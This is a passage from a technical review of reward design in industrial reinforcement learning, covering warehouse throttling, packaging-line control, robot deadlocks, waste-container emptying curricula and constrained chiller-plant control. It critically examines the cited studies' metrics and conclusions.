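The logs already express congestion as a percentage, while the backlog is a count. Suppose workers packed 1,000 packages and the stations labeled 900, so the backlog is 100. With weights of 0.3 upstream and 0.7 downstream and a congestion rate of 20%, the backlog would add 30 to the total penalty and the congestion only 0.14. The policy would then ignore congestion almost completely, and such large differences in scale can also make training unstable. Li and colleagues therefore convert the count into a rate:

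backlog rate = (packed − labeled) / packed.

In the example, the rate is 10% and adds 0.03 to the penalty. Because both parts are on the same scale, the weights mean that one percentage point of congestion adds as much to the penalty as 2.3 points of backlog.

The conversion makes each waiting package count for less on a busy day, a side effect the paper doesn't discuss. One more waiting package raises the rate by 0.1 points if workers have packed 1,000 packages, but by only 0.02 points if they have packed 5,000. This encourages the policy to throttle more on busy days. The best policy did throttle more than the existing controls at high volume and less at low and medium volume. The paper presents this as learned adaptation to the risk of congestion, but the reward formula may have contributed.

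The backlog rate also depends on the period over which the program counts packages. If the period is too short, the count misses much of the backlog and fluctuates a lot, partly because many packages are still on their way from packing to labeling. If it is too long, the policy's decisions barely affect the rate. A slowdown that holds back 50 packages adds 5 percentage points when the period covers 1,000 packages but half a point when it covers 10,000. For the period, Li and colleagues used the time within which 95% of packages had historically reached the stations from the upstream processes.

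They chose the discount factor by a similar argument, based on how long a throttling decision affects the warehouse. At γ = 0.6 and 15-minute steps, the first hour carries 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of the total weight, and a reward two hours away counts for less than 2% of an immediate one. At the sorting cell's γ of 0.99, the first hour would carry only 4% of the weight, and most of the return would depend on events that the current throttle setting hardly influences. Training with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.8 gave similar results, so the exact value seems to matter little here.

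### Scoring a policy from logs

Li and colleagues used the earlier part of the logs for training (65,088 samples) and the later part for testing (21,510 samples). A random split would have leaked information between the two sets, because neighboring samples share part of their history. They trained policies with three algorithms that learn from logged data, using five random seeds for each. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) restricts the policy to actions similar to those in the log. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions that the log doesn't contain. TD3+BC rewards the policy for imitating the logged actions.

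None of these policies has controlled a real warehouse. The main score comes from fitted Q evaluation, which estimates the return a new policy would earn:

1. A model predicts the return that follows from each situation and action.
2. For each logged step, the program adds the logged reward to γ times the model's prediction for the next situation, assuming that the new policy chooses the action there.
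3. The program adjusts the model to match these sums and repeats the process until the predictions settle.

Unlike the method that reweights recorded returns, fitted Q evaluation produces an estimate even where the new policy chooses different actions from the old controls. But its estimates for actions that are rare in the log are based on little data, and they affect its other estimates.

| Average change from the existing controls | CQL | BCQ | TD3+BC |
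|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated long-term reward | +22.97% | +10.49% | +9.90% |
| Estimated immediate reward | −114.20% | +0.64% | −2.93% |
| Average throttling duration | −3.18% | −7.65% | −0.57% |

The 22.97% figure, which the paper's abstract describes as an improvement in system health, is an improvement in the reward that the researchers designed, as predicted by a model trained on logs. It doesn't measure how many more packages would leave the warehouse. The throttling figure is easier to interpret, but it is small and depends heavily on one seed. Throttling fell by 9.14% with that seed and by 1.5 to 1.8% with the other four.

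The drop in immediate reward is harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues argue that a policy may give up immediate reward for long-term gains, which is possible in principle. Suppose the existing controls earn 1 per step, so their return at γ = 0.6 is 2.5. The two estimates would then give the CQL policy a reward of −0.14 at the first step and a return of 3.07. Its later rewards would have to average about 2.1, more than twice what the existing controls earn, even though it would keep making the kind of decision that lowers immediate reward. This looks less extreme if the rescaled rewards average close to zero, because a small change is then a large percentage. But at least one of the two models may be wrong about actions that rarely appear in the log.

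Results also varied across seeds here. Estimated immediate reward ranged from −226% to +17%, while estimated long-term reward ranged only from +19% to +27%. The only seed with a positive immediate result also reduced throttling the most, so a cautious engineer might prefer its policy to the one with the highest estimated long-term reward.

As a further check, Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how the warehouse would respond and ran each policy in this learned simulator for eight steps, or two hours. The simulator's average prediction error was 22.25%, compared with 52.31% for a simple linear model. CQL again came first, which supports choosing it, followed by BCQ, the existing controls and TD3+BC. But TD3+BC had beaten the existing controls by almost 10% in the fitted Q evaluation, so a gain of that size in one evaluation is weak evidence of a real improvement.

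The estimated long-term gain of CQL was 6.21% at low volume, 5.90% at medium volume and 1.89% at high volume. The gain was smallest at high volume, when congestion is most likely. It is unclear how these numbers fit with an overall gain of 22.97%, which is higher than all three.

CQL improved steadily with more training data when the upstream weight was 0.1 or 0.3, but at 0.5 or more, training was less stable and the gains were weaker. Li and colleagues conclude that downstream congestion should have the higher weight, because a full conveyor eventually slows everything upstream. That makes sense operationally, but the comparison mainly shows which rewards are easier to learn. Each policy's long-term score uses its own weights, so the scores can't show which policy would ship the most packages. An upstream weight of 0.1 makes one point of downstream congestion as bad as nine points of upstream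 backlog, which brings the reward closer to one that penalizes only downstream congestion.

### A packaging line with two ways to fail

*Robotic Packaging Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (Drijver, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2023) studies a packaging machine in which four robots move wrapped food products from one belt into boxes on another, five to a box. The product belt runs at a constant speed, but the number of products on it varies, and the controller can adjust only the speed of the box belt. If the box belt runs too slowly, products reach the end of the machine before there is a box for them, and if it runs too fast, boxes leave empty.

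The original problem is to minimize the number of lost products over a run, subject to five limits. Drijver and colleagues then simplified it for RL:

| Limit in the original problem | Treatment in training |
|---|---|
| At most 0.2% of products lost | Removed |
| No partly filled boxes | Removed |
| No empty boxes | Penalty for each empty box |
| Maximum acceleration of the box belt | Small penalty for every speed change |
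| Minimum and maximum belt speed | Enforced by scaling the policy's output |

The resulting reward at each step is

r = −μ_prod · (lost products) − μ_box · (empty boxes) − ζ · |change in speed|.

*Robotic Packaging Optimization with Reinforcement Learning and Real-World Data* (Drijver, 2023), the master's thesis behind the paper, lists the weights. The penalty is 1 for a lost product, 10 for an empty box, and 0.25 for a jump from the lowest to the highest belt speed, so four such jumps carry the same total penalty as one lost product.

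Drijver and colleagues removed the 0.2% limit on lost products because the reward already minimizes those losses. If any way of running the belt meets the limit, the one that loses the fewest products must meet it too. This is true of the original problem, but the new reward includes other penalties, so the argument needs to be checked for that reward.

A half-hour run has about 7,127 products, so the limit allows 14 losses. If a policy meets every requirement, its total penalty is at most 14, ignoring the small speed penalty and discounting. The best policy under the new reward can't have a higher total penalty, so it can't lose more than 14 products. The argument for removing the limit therefore still holds, at least for a policy that training has fully optimized.

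The empty-box penalty less reliably enforces the requirements. A policy that lets one empty box through and loses no products has a total penalty of 10, so this reward ranks it above a policy that loses 14 products but lets no empty boxes through, although only the second policy meets the requirements. A penalty of 15 would reverse that ranking. In practice, 10 was probably enough, because the trained policy lost only about three products per run, and a policy that lets even one empty box through can't beat that.

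The argument about partly filled boxes depends on the machine's scheduler, which assigns products and robots to boxes and prioritizes filling each box completely. However, the scheduler plans ahead assuming that the box belt's speed will stay constant. In early experiments, every speed change disrupted existing plans, so the policy learned to keep the speed constant, which was the best it could do. Changing the penalties would not have solved the problem, because the speed changes themselves caused the losses.

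Drijver and colleagues solved this problem by delaying each speed change by 12 seconds, on top of the machine's own 1.2-second delay. The scheduler can then use the future speed when it assigns products, so the policy no longer disrupts its plans. With this delay, removing the limit on partly filled boxes is reasonable if the robots carry out their plans correctly. If a robot on a real machine drops a product, a box may leave with only four products, and the reward doesn't penalize this.

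The penalty on speed changes replaced the acceleration limit because the policy tended to swing between high speeds, which saved products, and low speeds, which filled boxes. Drijver compared three rewards in 48 simulated half-hour runs each:

| Reward | Lost products per run | Mean acceleration of the box belt |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only above the acceleration limit | 2.46 | 0.0233 m/s² |
| Penalty for every speed change | 2.88 | 0.0025 m/s² |
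| Penalty for every speed change, plus shaping | 2.52 | 0.0086 m/s² |

Penalizing every change made the belt much smoother, and the small difference in lost products could easily be due to chance. The shaping term penalized an unassigned product or box more as it approached the end of the machine. This didn't clearly reduce losses, and it made the belt less smooth. Drijver suspects that the shaping term changed the best policy and suggests potential-based shaping instead.

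For the final test, Drijver and colleagues ran the simulator on 75.5 minutes of recorded product arrivals, divided into seven scenarios. The RL policy packed 99.94% of the products and lost an average of 1.28 per scenario. The rule-based controller that the machine had used for years packed 99.31% and lost 19. Neither let an empty or partly filled box through, but the rule-based controller missed the 99.8% requirement and exceeded the acceleration limit in every scenario. It tended to speed up and then brake sharply when a box was about to leave unfilled, whereas the RL policy slowed slightly in advance.

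This is stronger evidence than a predicted reward, because the simulator counts products and boxes. But the policy has not run on a physical machine, and the recorded data excluded start-ups and interruptions in the product supply, which are probably the hardest situations for the controller.

### Penalizing the stall itself

In a deadlock, each vehicle waits for another to move, and the blockage never clears by itself. Sørensen, Nielsen and Karstoft (2020) trained a policy to route baggage carriers in simulated airport systems. The policy kept deadlocks under control at higher loads than methods that always choose the shortest path could, but it didn't eliminate them.

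A reward can penalize a deadlock through the idle time it causes. *Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for a Deadlock Capable Transport System* (Müller, Reggelin et al., 2023) simulates up to four vehicles on single-lane tracks between two processing stations. A delivery earns +1, a collision −1, and picking up an item or placing it in the right station +0.1. Each vehicle also receives −0.01 per second for every idle station, so a deadlock that leaves both stations idle for 50 seconds cancels the reward for one delivery. Because the penalty grows with the downtime, the designer doesn't have to estimate in advance how long a deadlock will last. However, a vehicle is also penalized when a station is idle for reasons the vehicle can't influence.

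Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, found that RL policies outperformed rules in complex, congested layouts. Where vehicles had plenty of room, rules remained competitive and needed less computation.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, penalize the stall directly and compare several penalty sizes. Their policy doesn't steer the robots itself. It decides the order in which a planning program finds paths for them, and robots later in the order have to avoid the paths of those before them. For N robots, the reward is

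R = −(1/N) Σ (dᵢ + κcᵢ + σsᵢ),

where dᵢ is robot i's average distance to its upcoming goals. The term cᵢ is 1 if the robot's plan for the next five steps is only to wait, and sᵢ is 1 if the planner finds no path for it. Both are otherwise 0. The weights κ and σ are both 1,000, so one stalled robot counts as much as 1,000 grid cells of remaining distance.

Zheng and colleagues tested the weights of the stall and missing-path penalties by training new policies with one weight set to 0, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 and the other held at 1,000. They used a crowded simulated warehouse with 120 robots and narrow aisles. Without the stall penalty, the robots completed fewer tasks. A penalty of 100 made training more stable, 1,000 gave the best results, and 10,000 brought no further gain. The missing-path penalty followed the same pattern, with larger differences. The best values depend on the size of the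 warehouse, because longer distances require larger penalties.

With both weights at 1,000 and five candidate orders per decision, the policy completed 11.3 tasks per robot in this warehouse, compared with 8.2 when the program chose the candidates at random. It learned to give priority to robots deep inside a jam. Robots at the edge then backed away from their goals to let the others out. The distance term penalizes this maneuver, just as a distance term penalizes pulling a stuck peg out of its hole, but the penalty for a few extra cells is small compared with the 1,000 for a stalled robot.

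The largest penalty was harmless for the robot, but it probably wouldn't be on a conveyor. The stall penalty applies when the robot stands still, so the robot can't avoid it by doing nothing. A throttling controller can avoid congestion by holding packages back, so a penalty ten times too large could leave the belt nearly empty.

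## Overflowing containers in a waste-sorting plant

At the end of a waste-sorting plant, sorted plastic keeps falling into containers, so a controller fails if it waits too long and lets one overflow. *ContainerGym* (Pendyala, Dettmer and colleagues, 2023) presents a public simulator of this stage, built from a real plant's data.

Each container collects one material and holds up to 40 units. Its volume after the next step is

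v′ = max(0, v + α + ε),

where v is the current volume, α is the container's average gain per step and ε is random noise, which covers both the uneven inflow and the sensor's errors. When the controller empties a container, a belt carries all its contents to a press that makes bales. The press is then busy for

β + λ⌊v/b⌋

seconds, where β is the start-up time, λ is the time per bale, b is the volume of one bale and the brackets mean rounding down. Presses are large and expensive, so many containers share one or two of them. At each step, which lasts one or two minutes, the controller empties one container or does nothing. If every press is busy, the emptying fails and the container keeps filling.

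The best time to empty a container is when it holds enough for a whole number of bales, because any surplus has to go back to the container by a route that uses a lot of energy. Larger loads are generally better, since one start-up then serves more bales, but a fuller container leaves less time to deal with problems before it overflows. Suppose two containers each gain 2 units a minute and reach their best volume of 30 together. Unless emptied, both will overflow five minutes later. If the press needs six minutes for the first, the second overflows, and people have to stop and restart the plant. The controller should have emptied one of them earlier, while the press was free and neither looked urgent.

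### What one emptying earns

Doing nothing earns 0. Trying to empty a container when it is already empty or when no press is free earns −0.1. An overflow earns −1 and ends the episode. Any other emptying earns

r = −0.1 + Σ (hᵢ + 0.1) · exp(−(v − vᵢ)²/(2wᵢ²)),

which is a row of bell-shaped peaks. Each peak i has a preferred volume vᵢ, a height hᵢ of at most 1 and a width wᵢ. The best volume has a height of 1, so emptying there earns −0.1 + 1.1 = 1. Emptying one width away earns −0.1 + 1.1 × 0.607 = 0.57, and two widths away only 0.05, if no other peak is near. Beyond about 2.2 widths, the reward is negative and doing nothing would have been better at that step.

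One perfect emptying cancels the overflow penalty, but an overflow also ends the episode, as a jam does, so the agent loses all future rewards. With five containers and two presses, the best policy trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, earned 51.4 over 600 steps, or about 0.086 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the software's default, the lost rewards are worth about 8.6. An overflow therefore lowers the return of a good policy by nearly 10, but lowers that of a policy early in training by little more than 1, because it has little future reward to lose.

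This difference affects how long waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a container is at a lower peak worth 0.8 and could reach the peak worth 1. For a beginner with no future rewards to lose, waiting is better if the risk of an overflow is below 0.2/2, or 10%. For the good policy, the risk must be below 0.2/10.6, or about 2%.

### Why the plain learner emptied too early

When trained with one-minute steps, the best PPO policy in that five-container plant emptied the two slowest containers too soon. More than 90% of those emptyings were near the third-best peak. Training with two-minute steps moved the emptyings toward the best peak and raised the score from 38.6 to 51.4 when both policies were tested with two-minute steps.

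Discounting probably explains part of this. The slowest containers can take 300 one-minute steps to reach their best volume, and at γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for 5% of an immediate one. With two-minute steps, the same wait takes 150 steps and the reward counts for 22%.

The controller is also rewarded per emptying, not per unit of volume. Suppose a container reaches its best peak after 300 steps and a lower peak after 150, and a press is always free. Without discounting, repeatedly emptying at the lower peak earns more if that peak is worth more than 0.5, because the controller collects it twice as often. At γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.18. Two-minute steps raise it to 0.32, and a discount factor of 0.999 with one-minute steps would raise it to 0.46. Pendyala and colleagues chose the peak heights to favor large loads, but early emptying may still have maximized the discounted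 reward.

Exploration is another obstacle. An untrained policy for 11 containers chooses among 12 actions roughly at random. If a press is always free, the policy has about a five-in-a-trillion chance of leaving a particular container alone for 300 steps. Busy presses block many attempts to empty containers, and training runs start with containers at random volumes up to 30. The policy therefore encounters some full containers, but it rarely experiences the long wait for one to fill.

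A control experiment with 11 containers and 11 presses separates this problem from the competition for presses. The best policy in this setup is to empty each container at its best volume, but none of the three algorithms tested (PPO, TRPO and DQN) learned it. PPO selected an emptying action in more than 30% of its steps, compared with 17.4% for a rule that waited until a container was within 1 unit of its best volume. About 90% of the rule's positive rewards were at least 0.75.

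### A curriculum in five phases

The curriculum in *Solving a Real-World Optimization Problem Using Proximal Policy Optimization with Curriculum Learning* (Pendyala, Atamna and Glasmachers, 2024) changed both the reward and the simulated plant, whereas a curriculum in assembly changed where the peg started. The final version of the simulated plant had 11 containers and two presses.

| Phase | Training steps | Reward | Simulated plant |
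|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 million | One bell-shaped peak, plus rewards for volume and safety | Steady filling, a press for every container, 25 steps per episode |
| 2 | 1 million | 1 within 0.5 units of the ideal volume, otherwise −0.1 | As in phase 1 |
| 3 | 1 million | As in phase 2, with a small penalty for every emptying | As in phase 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 million | As in phase 2 | Random filling, two shared presses, up to 600 steps per episode |
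| 5 | 0.5 million | As in phase 2 | As in phase 4 |

The short episodes in phase 1 start with containers close to their ideal volumes, so each one offers 8 to 11 chances for a good emptying. At every step, each container the controller leaves alone also earns

1 − √((v* − v)/v*),

where v* is its ideal volume. A half-full container, measured against v*, earns 0.29 and one at 95% earns 0.78, but above v* the reward drops to −0.1. The policy therefore gets credit for waiting long before an emptying pays off. Each safe step adds 0.2, and an overflow earns −30. The total is a weighted sum of these parts.

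Phase 3 discourages emptying a container twice when once would do. In phase 4, the policy stays fixed while the algorithm relearns its estimates of future reward, because the random filling and shared presses have made the old estimates wrong. The policy can change again in phase 5, but only slightly at each update.

Pendyala and colleagues compared the result with a PPO policy trained only on the bell-shaped reward and with a hand-written controller similar to the one the plant uses now. The hand-written controller aims for the ideal volumes and empties any container that reaches 37 units.

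| Controller | Emptyings | Average deviation from ideal volume | Actions above the 40-unit limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 62 | 15.2 | 27.1% |
| PPO with curriculum | 56 | 3.6 | 1.7% |
| Hand-written rules | 62 | 4.5 | 0% |

The curriculum clearly improved PPO, and the resulting policy used the presses 12% less than the rules did, but the rules were still safer. If the 56 emptyings are the average for a ten-hour test run, the policy's 1.7% violation rate is about one violation per run, which is a lot if each one stops the plant. The paper describes this rate as near zero. An obvious test would have been to add an emergency rule at 37 units to the learned policy.

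### Why stages differ from a permanent bonus

The reward for nearly full containers isn't potential-based, so it doesn't cancel out over a run. A container that fills steadily earns an average of 1/3 per step, or about 100 over a 300-step fill, compared with 1 for emptying it, before weighting and discounting. If the designer kept this reward permanently, emptying at 80% of the ideal volume would cut the average to 0.24 per step. This would discourage the controller from emptying containers early, even when doing so would free the press for another container.

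A curriculum removes the bonus once the agent has learned the behavior it was meant to encourage. A crude bonus is much less dangerous this way, because only the last reward determines which policy is best, and the earlier rewards just set the starting point for the search. But training is finite, so behavior learned in an early phase can remain in the final policy, whether it helps or hurts.

Pendyala and Glasmachers (2025), in *Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning*, provide a good example. They simulated 7 to 12 containers with a single press. Each container had a higher preferred volume, at roughly 60 to 75% of capacity, and a lower one at 30 to 40% as a fallback. Their curriculum had three phases:

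1. The reward has one bell-shaped peak, at the higher volume, so the policy learns to wait.
2. A second peak appears at the lower volume. The policy stays fixed for part of this phase while the estimates of future reward adjust.
3. An emptying within 1 unit of either volume earns 1, and any other valid emptying earns 0. Each update can change the policy only slightly.

The last reward does not favor the higher volume. A container reaches the lower volume in about half the time, so a policy could collect nearly twice as much reward per hour by emptying at that volume if the press had room. Yet in the median training run with nine containers, the finished policy emptied at the higher volume about 20 times as often as at the lower one. The policy must have learned to do this in the earlier phases, and the limit on changes in phase 3 probably preserved the behavior.

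Plain PPO, trained without the phases, almost never reached the higher volume. It made about 30 to 35 emptying actions per container, compared with about 20 after the curriculum. For the 12-container plant, the paper gives no results for plain PPO on these measures and reports that overflows often ended its runs early.

### An override for doing nothing

The curriculum taught the policy when to empty each container but not how to keep two containers from needing the press at once. Pendyala and Glasmachers call such a conflict a collision, and they count every step in which at least two containers approach or exceed their ideal volumes while the press is busy. To reduce collisions, they added a separate program rather than changing the policy.

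They first simulated pairs of containers two million times, with random fill rates, and labeled each step according to whether it led to a collision. From these examples, they trained a classifier, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Its inputs are the two volumes, their distances from the preferred volumes, the average fill rates and their variability, and optionally the previous volumes. During operation, the combined system works as follows:

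1. The policy proposes an action. If it wants to empty a container, the system accepts this.
2. If the policy wants to do nothing, the classifier estimates the collision risk for every pair of containers.
3. Among the containers near a preferred volume, the system finds the one with the highest risk.
4. If that risk exceeds a threshold, the system empties this container. Otherwise, it does nothing.

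Unlike an action mask used in training, this override doesn't affect what the policy learns. It also only replaces the decision to wait, so it can't stop a bad emptying that blocks the press.

The table shows the median training runs. Each test episode had up to 600 one-minute steps.

| Containers | Collision steps, curriculum only | Collision steps, with override | Higher-volume emptyings per lower-volume one, curriculum only | The same ratio, with override |
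|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 81.6 | 34.4 | 18.6 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 98.6 | 80.6 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 153.4 | 117.0 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 189.8 | 145.4 | 11.7 | 3.1 |
| 11 | 156.4 | 148.4 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 195.8 | 175.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

With seven containers, the override cut collisions by 58%, mostly by using the lower volume much more often. It cut them by 18 to 24% with eight to ten containers, 5% with 11, and 10% with 12. The last two differences are smaller than the spread between test runs. Pendyala and Glasmachers reported the results at the classifier thresholds that gave the most consistent performance, which may slightly overstate the override's benefit.

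The paper counts an emptying as a safety violation if the container is more than 5 units above its higher preferred volume, which can happen well below the 40-unit limit. The share of such emptyings was lower with the override for every number of containers. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't give overflow counts, and a plant manager would also want to know how often the plant stopped.

Idle time and volume processed appear only as bar charts. With the override, the press was generally idle for less time, and the system processed about as much material or more. Neither result is strong evidence of better control. Replacing a decision to wait with an emptying makes the press busier almost by definition, and smaller loads add start-ups. The controller can't change how much plastic falls into the containers, so any two controllers that avoid overflows will process similar amounts over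 a long run.

Idle time also fell as the number of containers rose, and was almost zero at 12. Pendyala and Glasmachers conclude that up to about 11 containers can share a press, and that a plant with more may need another press. That limit seems generous, because at 11 containers collisions still took up a quarter of all steps in the median run, compared with 6% at seven.

### Could the policy have learned to look ahead?

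None of the policies in the 2023 benchmark anticipated that the press would be busy, although an overflow earned a penalty and ended the episode. *Optimizing Industrial Processes through Reinforcement Learning* (Pendyala, 2026) concludes that RL without a model of the plant struggles to foresee conflicts over the press. The experiments support this for the algorithms and rewards tested, but they do not rule out several other explanations.

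One explanation for the overflows is that the penalty was applied in the wrong training phase. The −30 for an overflow belonged to phase 1 of the 2024 curriculum, when every container had its own press, so two containers could never need the same one at once. The policy could learn from the penalty not to let a container overfill, but not that another container might need the press first. When containers share presses, the mistake is often a decision to wait, made several minutes before the overflow, when every volume still looks fine. A larger penalty would lower the reward for an overflow without showing which decision caused it. It could also teach the policy to empty every container early. These studies didn't vary the penalty, so its best size is unknown.

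Missing information is a less convincing explanation, because the policies could observe every volume and the time until the press would be free. They didn't observe fill rates, but each container's average rate stays the same, so a network can learn it during training. With 11 containers and two presses, the best DQN run scored 72.2 and the best PPO run 54.3 on the same observations, so PPO wasn't using all the information it had. The median DQN run scored only 24.1. Recent volumes might help, because a policy can't tell from a single noisy reading whether a container has started to fill faster. The classifier could use both recent volumes and fill rates, so its success may be due to planning, better inputs or both.

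Longer training might have helped more, at least in the 2024 study. Its policy could adapt to shared presses only in phase 5, which lasted 0.5 million steps (at least 833 episodes) and allowed only small updates. But PPO in the 2023 benchmark trained for 5 million steps with two shared presses and 11 containers and still didn't learn to look ahead. A shortage of examples is also unlikely to be the whole problem in a plant where collisions occupy up to a third of all steps. In the 2025 version, longer training on the last reward could weaken the preference for large loads, since that reward doesn't favor them.

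A fairer test would give the policy the classifier's risk estimates as an extra observation and continue training in the shared plant. If collisions then fell as much as they did with the override, that would mean the policy had lacked a usable warning. If they didn't, the more likely cause would be the reward or the training algorithm.

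## Cooling and heating buildings: a penalty or a constraint

The controllers in the waste-sorting studies had to learn from a penalty not to let containers overflow. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane used no such penalties when they tested RL on the cooling systems of two real sites, a university and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trials.

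Both sites have a chiller plant, which makes cold water for the air conditioning and releases the heat outdoors through cooling towers. Every five minutes, the controller chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. The reward is minus the energy the plant uses in those five minutes.

The best policy under that reward alone would be to switch everything off. The building stays cool only because the engineers wrote 59 limits on the actions and 24 on later sensor readings.

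### Discarding actions instead of penalizing them

The system works as follows:

1. Each day, the program retrains ten neural networks on data from the plant. For a given situation and action, each network predicts the average energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each limited sensor will reach.
2. Every five minutes, the program generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respect the limits on actions.
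3. It discards every combination whose predicted sensor readings would break a limit. It adds a safety margin to each prediction, equal to the standard deviation across the ten networks, so the margin grows where they disagree.
4. Of the remaining combinations, it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again allowing for disagreement. In 5% of decisions, it tries a promising but uncertain combination to gather information.
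5. The building's own control system checks the settings before applying them. If no combination is left, or the plant breaks a limit by more than a tolerated amount, the old rule-based controller takes over.

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F. One combination uses 200 kW, with a predicted peak of 44.2°F and a margin of 0.3°F. Another uses 190 kW, with a predicted peak of 44.8°F and a margin of 0.4°F. The program discards the second because its peak plus margin is 45.2°F, which exceeds the limit. With a penalty instead of a constraint, a large enough energy saving could have outweighed the risk.

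Luo and colleagues chose this design partly because they found penalty values very hard to get. Small violations of the sensor limits were acceptable, but nobody could easily say how large an energy saving would justify one.

In each three-month trial, the RL system and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The analysis left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. RL used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within the sensor limits about as often as the rules did. Trane had tuned its rules before the trials, so the savings at an average plant might be larger. But the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment ran close to capacity, so the savings over a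 full year might be smaller.

### Conflicting limits and misleading data

The engineers avoided penalty weights, but they had to set workable constraints instead. The facility managers had never needed to write their limits as inequalities, and some of the resulting limits contradicted each other, so no action satisfied them all. Others were too tight, which the engineers noticed when the old rules took actions that the RL system would have chosen but was not allowed to take. They then worked with Trane to relax the limits.

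The networks also couldn't be used to enforce every limit, because they predicted only 15 minutes ahead. A chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so Luo and colleagues used a hand-written rule to set the number of chillers.

Evaluating the networks was at least as difficult. The old controller had hardly varied some settings, so a network could predict energy use well from the sensor readings alone and still be useless for choosing an action. The team built tests with known answers, such as how energy use changes when a second chiller starts at low load. They also selected the networks' inputs by hand and trained only on data from the RL system's own operation, although the old controller's log was about ten times larger.

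New data arrived slowly, at about 300 samples a day. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) explains that engineers have to negotiate with a facility how much a controller may experiment, and that the facility often wants it to start saving energy soon. The trials were too short to test each fix separately, so it is unclear how much each part of the system contributed to the savings.

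Luo and colleagues welcomed one behavior that deserves more suspicion. A chiller's sensor at one point read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied, and the RL system learned to set the chiller to 47°F. They describe this as correcting for a badly calibrated sensor, which is right if the main pipe's sensor was accurate. If that sensor read 2°F too low, the water was really at 47°F, and the system had learned to exploit an error in the measurement used to enforce the limit.

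### Later deployments

The method grew out of earlier work in Google's data centers. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) reported that a similar system was directly controlling the cooling in several of them and saving around 30% of the energy on average. DeepMind's algorithms were still running there in July 2022, according to The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022). In a separate Google paper, *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) used model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with a model of the plant at every step and applies the first planned action. They learned the model from data after a few hours of exploration on a server floor.

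The companies closest to the trials with Trane have since taken different approaches. Former Google engineers founded Phaidra to bring this kind of control to industry, but its October 2026 agreement with Aligned Data Centers covers a read-only system that looks for early signs of faults and advises staff, as Salivio (2026) reports in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*. Trane Technologies bought the control company BrainBox AI in January 2025. BrainBox's system cut energy use by nearly 15% at three grocery warehouses, according to Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025), and the companies plan to install it at more than 30 sites. The newest method from Trane Technologies (2026), MPC with a learned model, saved up to 19% in early testing, but field trials are still to come.

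Direct comparisons in real buildings are rare. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of RL studies on building control were tested in a real building. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran each method for a month in an occupied house. MPC saved 18.1% of the heat pump's energy (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9%) and RL saved 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3%). These intervals are too wide to show which method is better.

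*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling system from November 2026 in which an RL policy proposes valve positions for 104 units. The building doesn't carry out these proposals yet. Fixed rules outside the policy would limit each change to 10 percentage points. The reward penalizes energy use above a target but gives no bonus for using less, because a bonus would reward the policy for closing valves even as comfort collapsed.

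### What an extra degree costs

None of these projects tested the same controller once with a penalty and once with a hard limit. The result of such a test would depend largely on the limit's shadow price, which is the extra cost of tightening the limit slightly.

Suppose a room should be at 21°C and would settle at 18°C without heating. Warming it from 18 to 19°C costs 10 cents an hour, from 19 to 20°C another 20 cents, and from 20 to 21°C another 30 cents. The shadow price of the 21°C requirement is therefore 30 cents per degree per hour. If the designer replaces the requirement with a penalty for every degree below 21, the best controller does the following:

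| Penalty per degree per hour | Best temperature |
|---|---|
| 5 cents | 18°C |
| 15 cents | 19°C |
| 25 cents | 20°C |
| 31 cents | 21°C |
| 3,000 cents | 21°C |

If the penalty is below the shadow price, the controller saves money by leaving the room too cold. A penalty above the shadow price is called an exact penalty because it gives the same solution as a hard limit, and raising it further doesn't change that solution.

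The result requires a penalty that grows in proportion to the shortfall. A squared penalty is almost zero near the limit, so a small shortfall always saves more than it adds in penalty. With a penalty of 50 cents times the square of the shortfall, the best temperature is 20.7°C, because lowering it further would add more in penalty than it saves. A larger weight reduces the shortfall but never eliminates it.

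The theorem also describes only the best solution, not the result of training. A solver that finds the best action can use an exact penalty immediately, whereas an RL algorithm first has to discover which actions avoid the penalty.

### One building controller, two treatments of comfort

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues tested both cases in the Smart Buildings Challenge, a NeurIPS 2026 competition (*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, 2026). One policy has to control the heating, ventilation and cooling of simulated office buildings it was not trained on. The competition is open until January 15, 2027, and its organizers, Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, plan live trials at four real sites afterwards (*The Smart Buildings Challenge*, 2026).

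The reward at each five-minute step is

r = −(0.6c + 0.2e + 0.2g),

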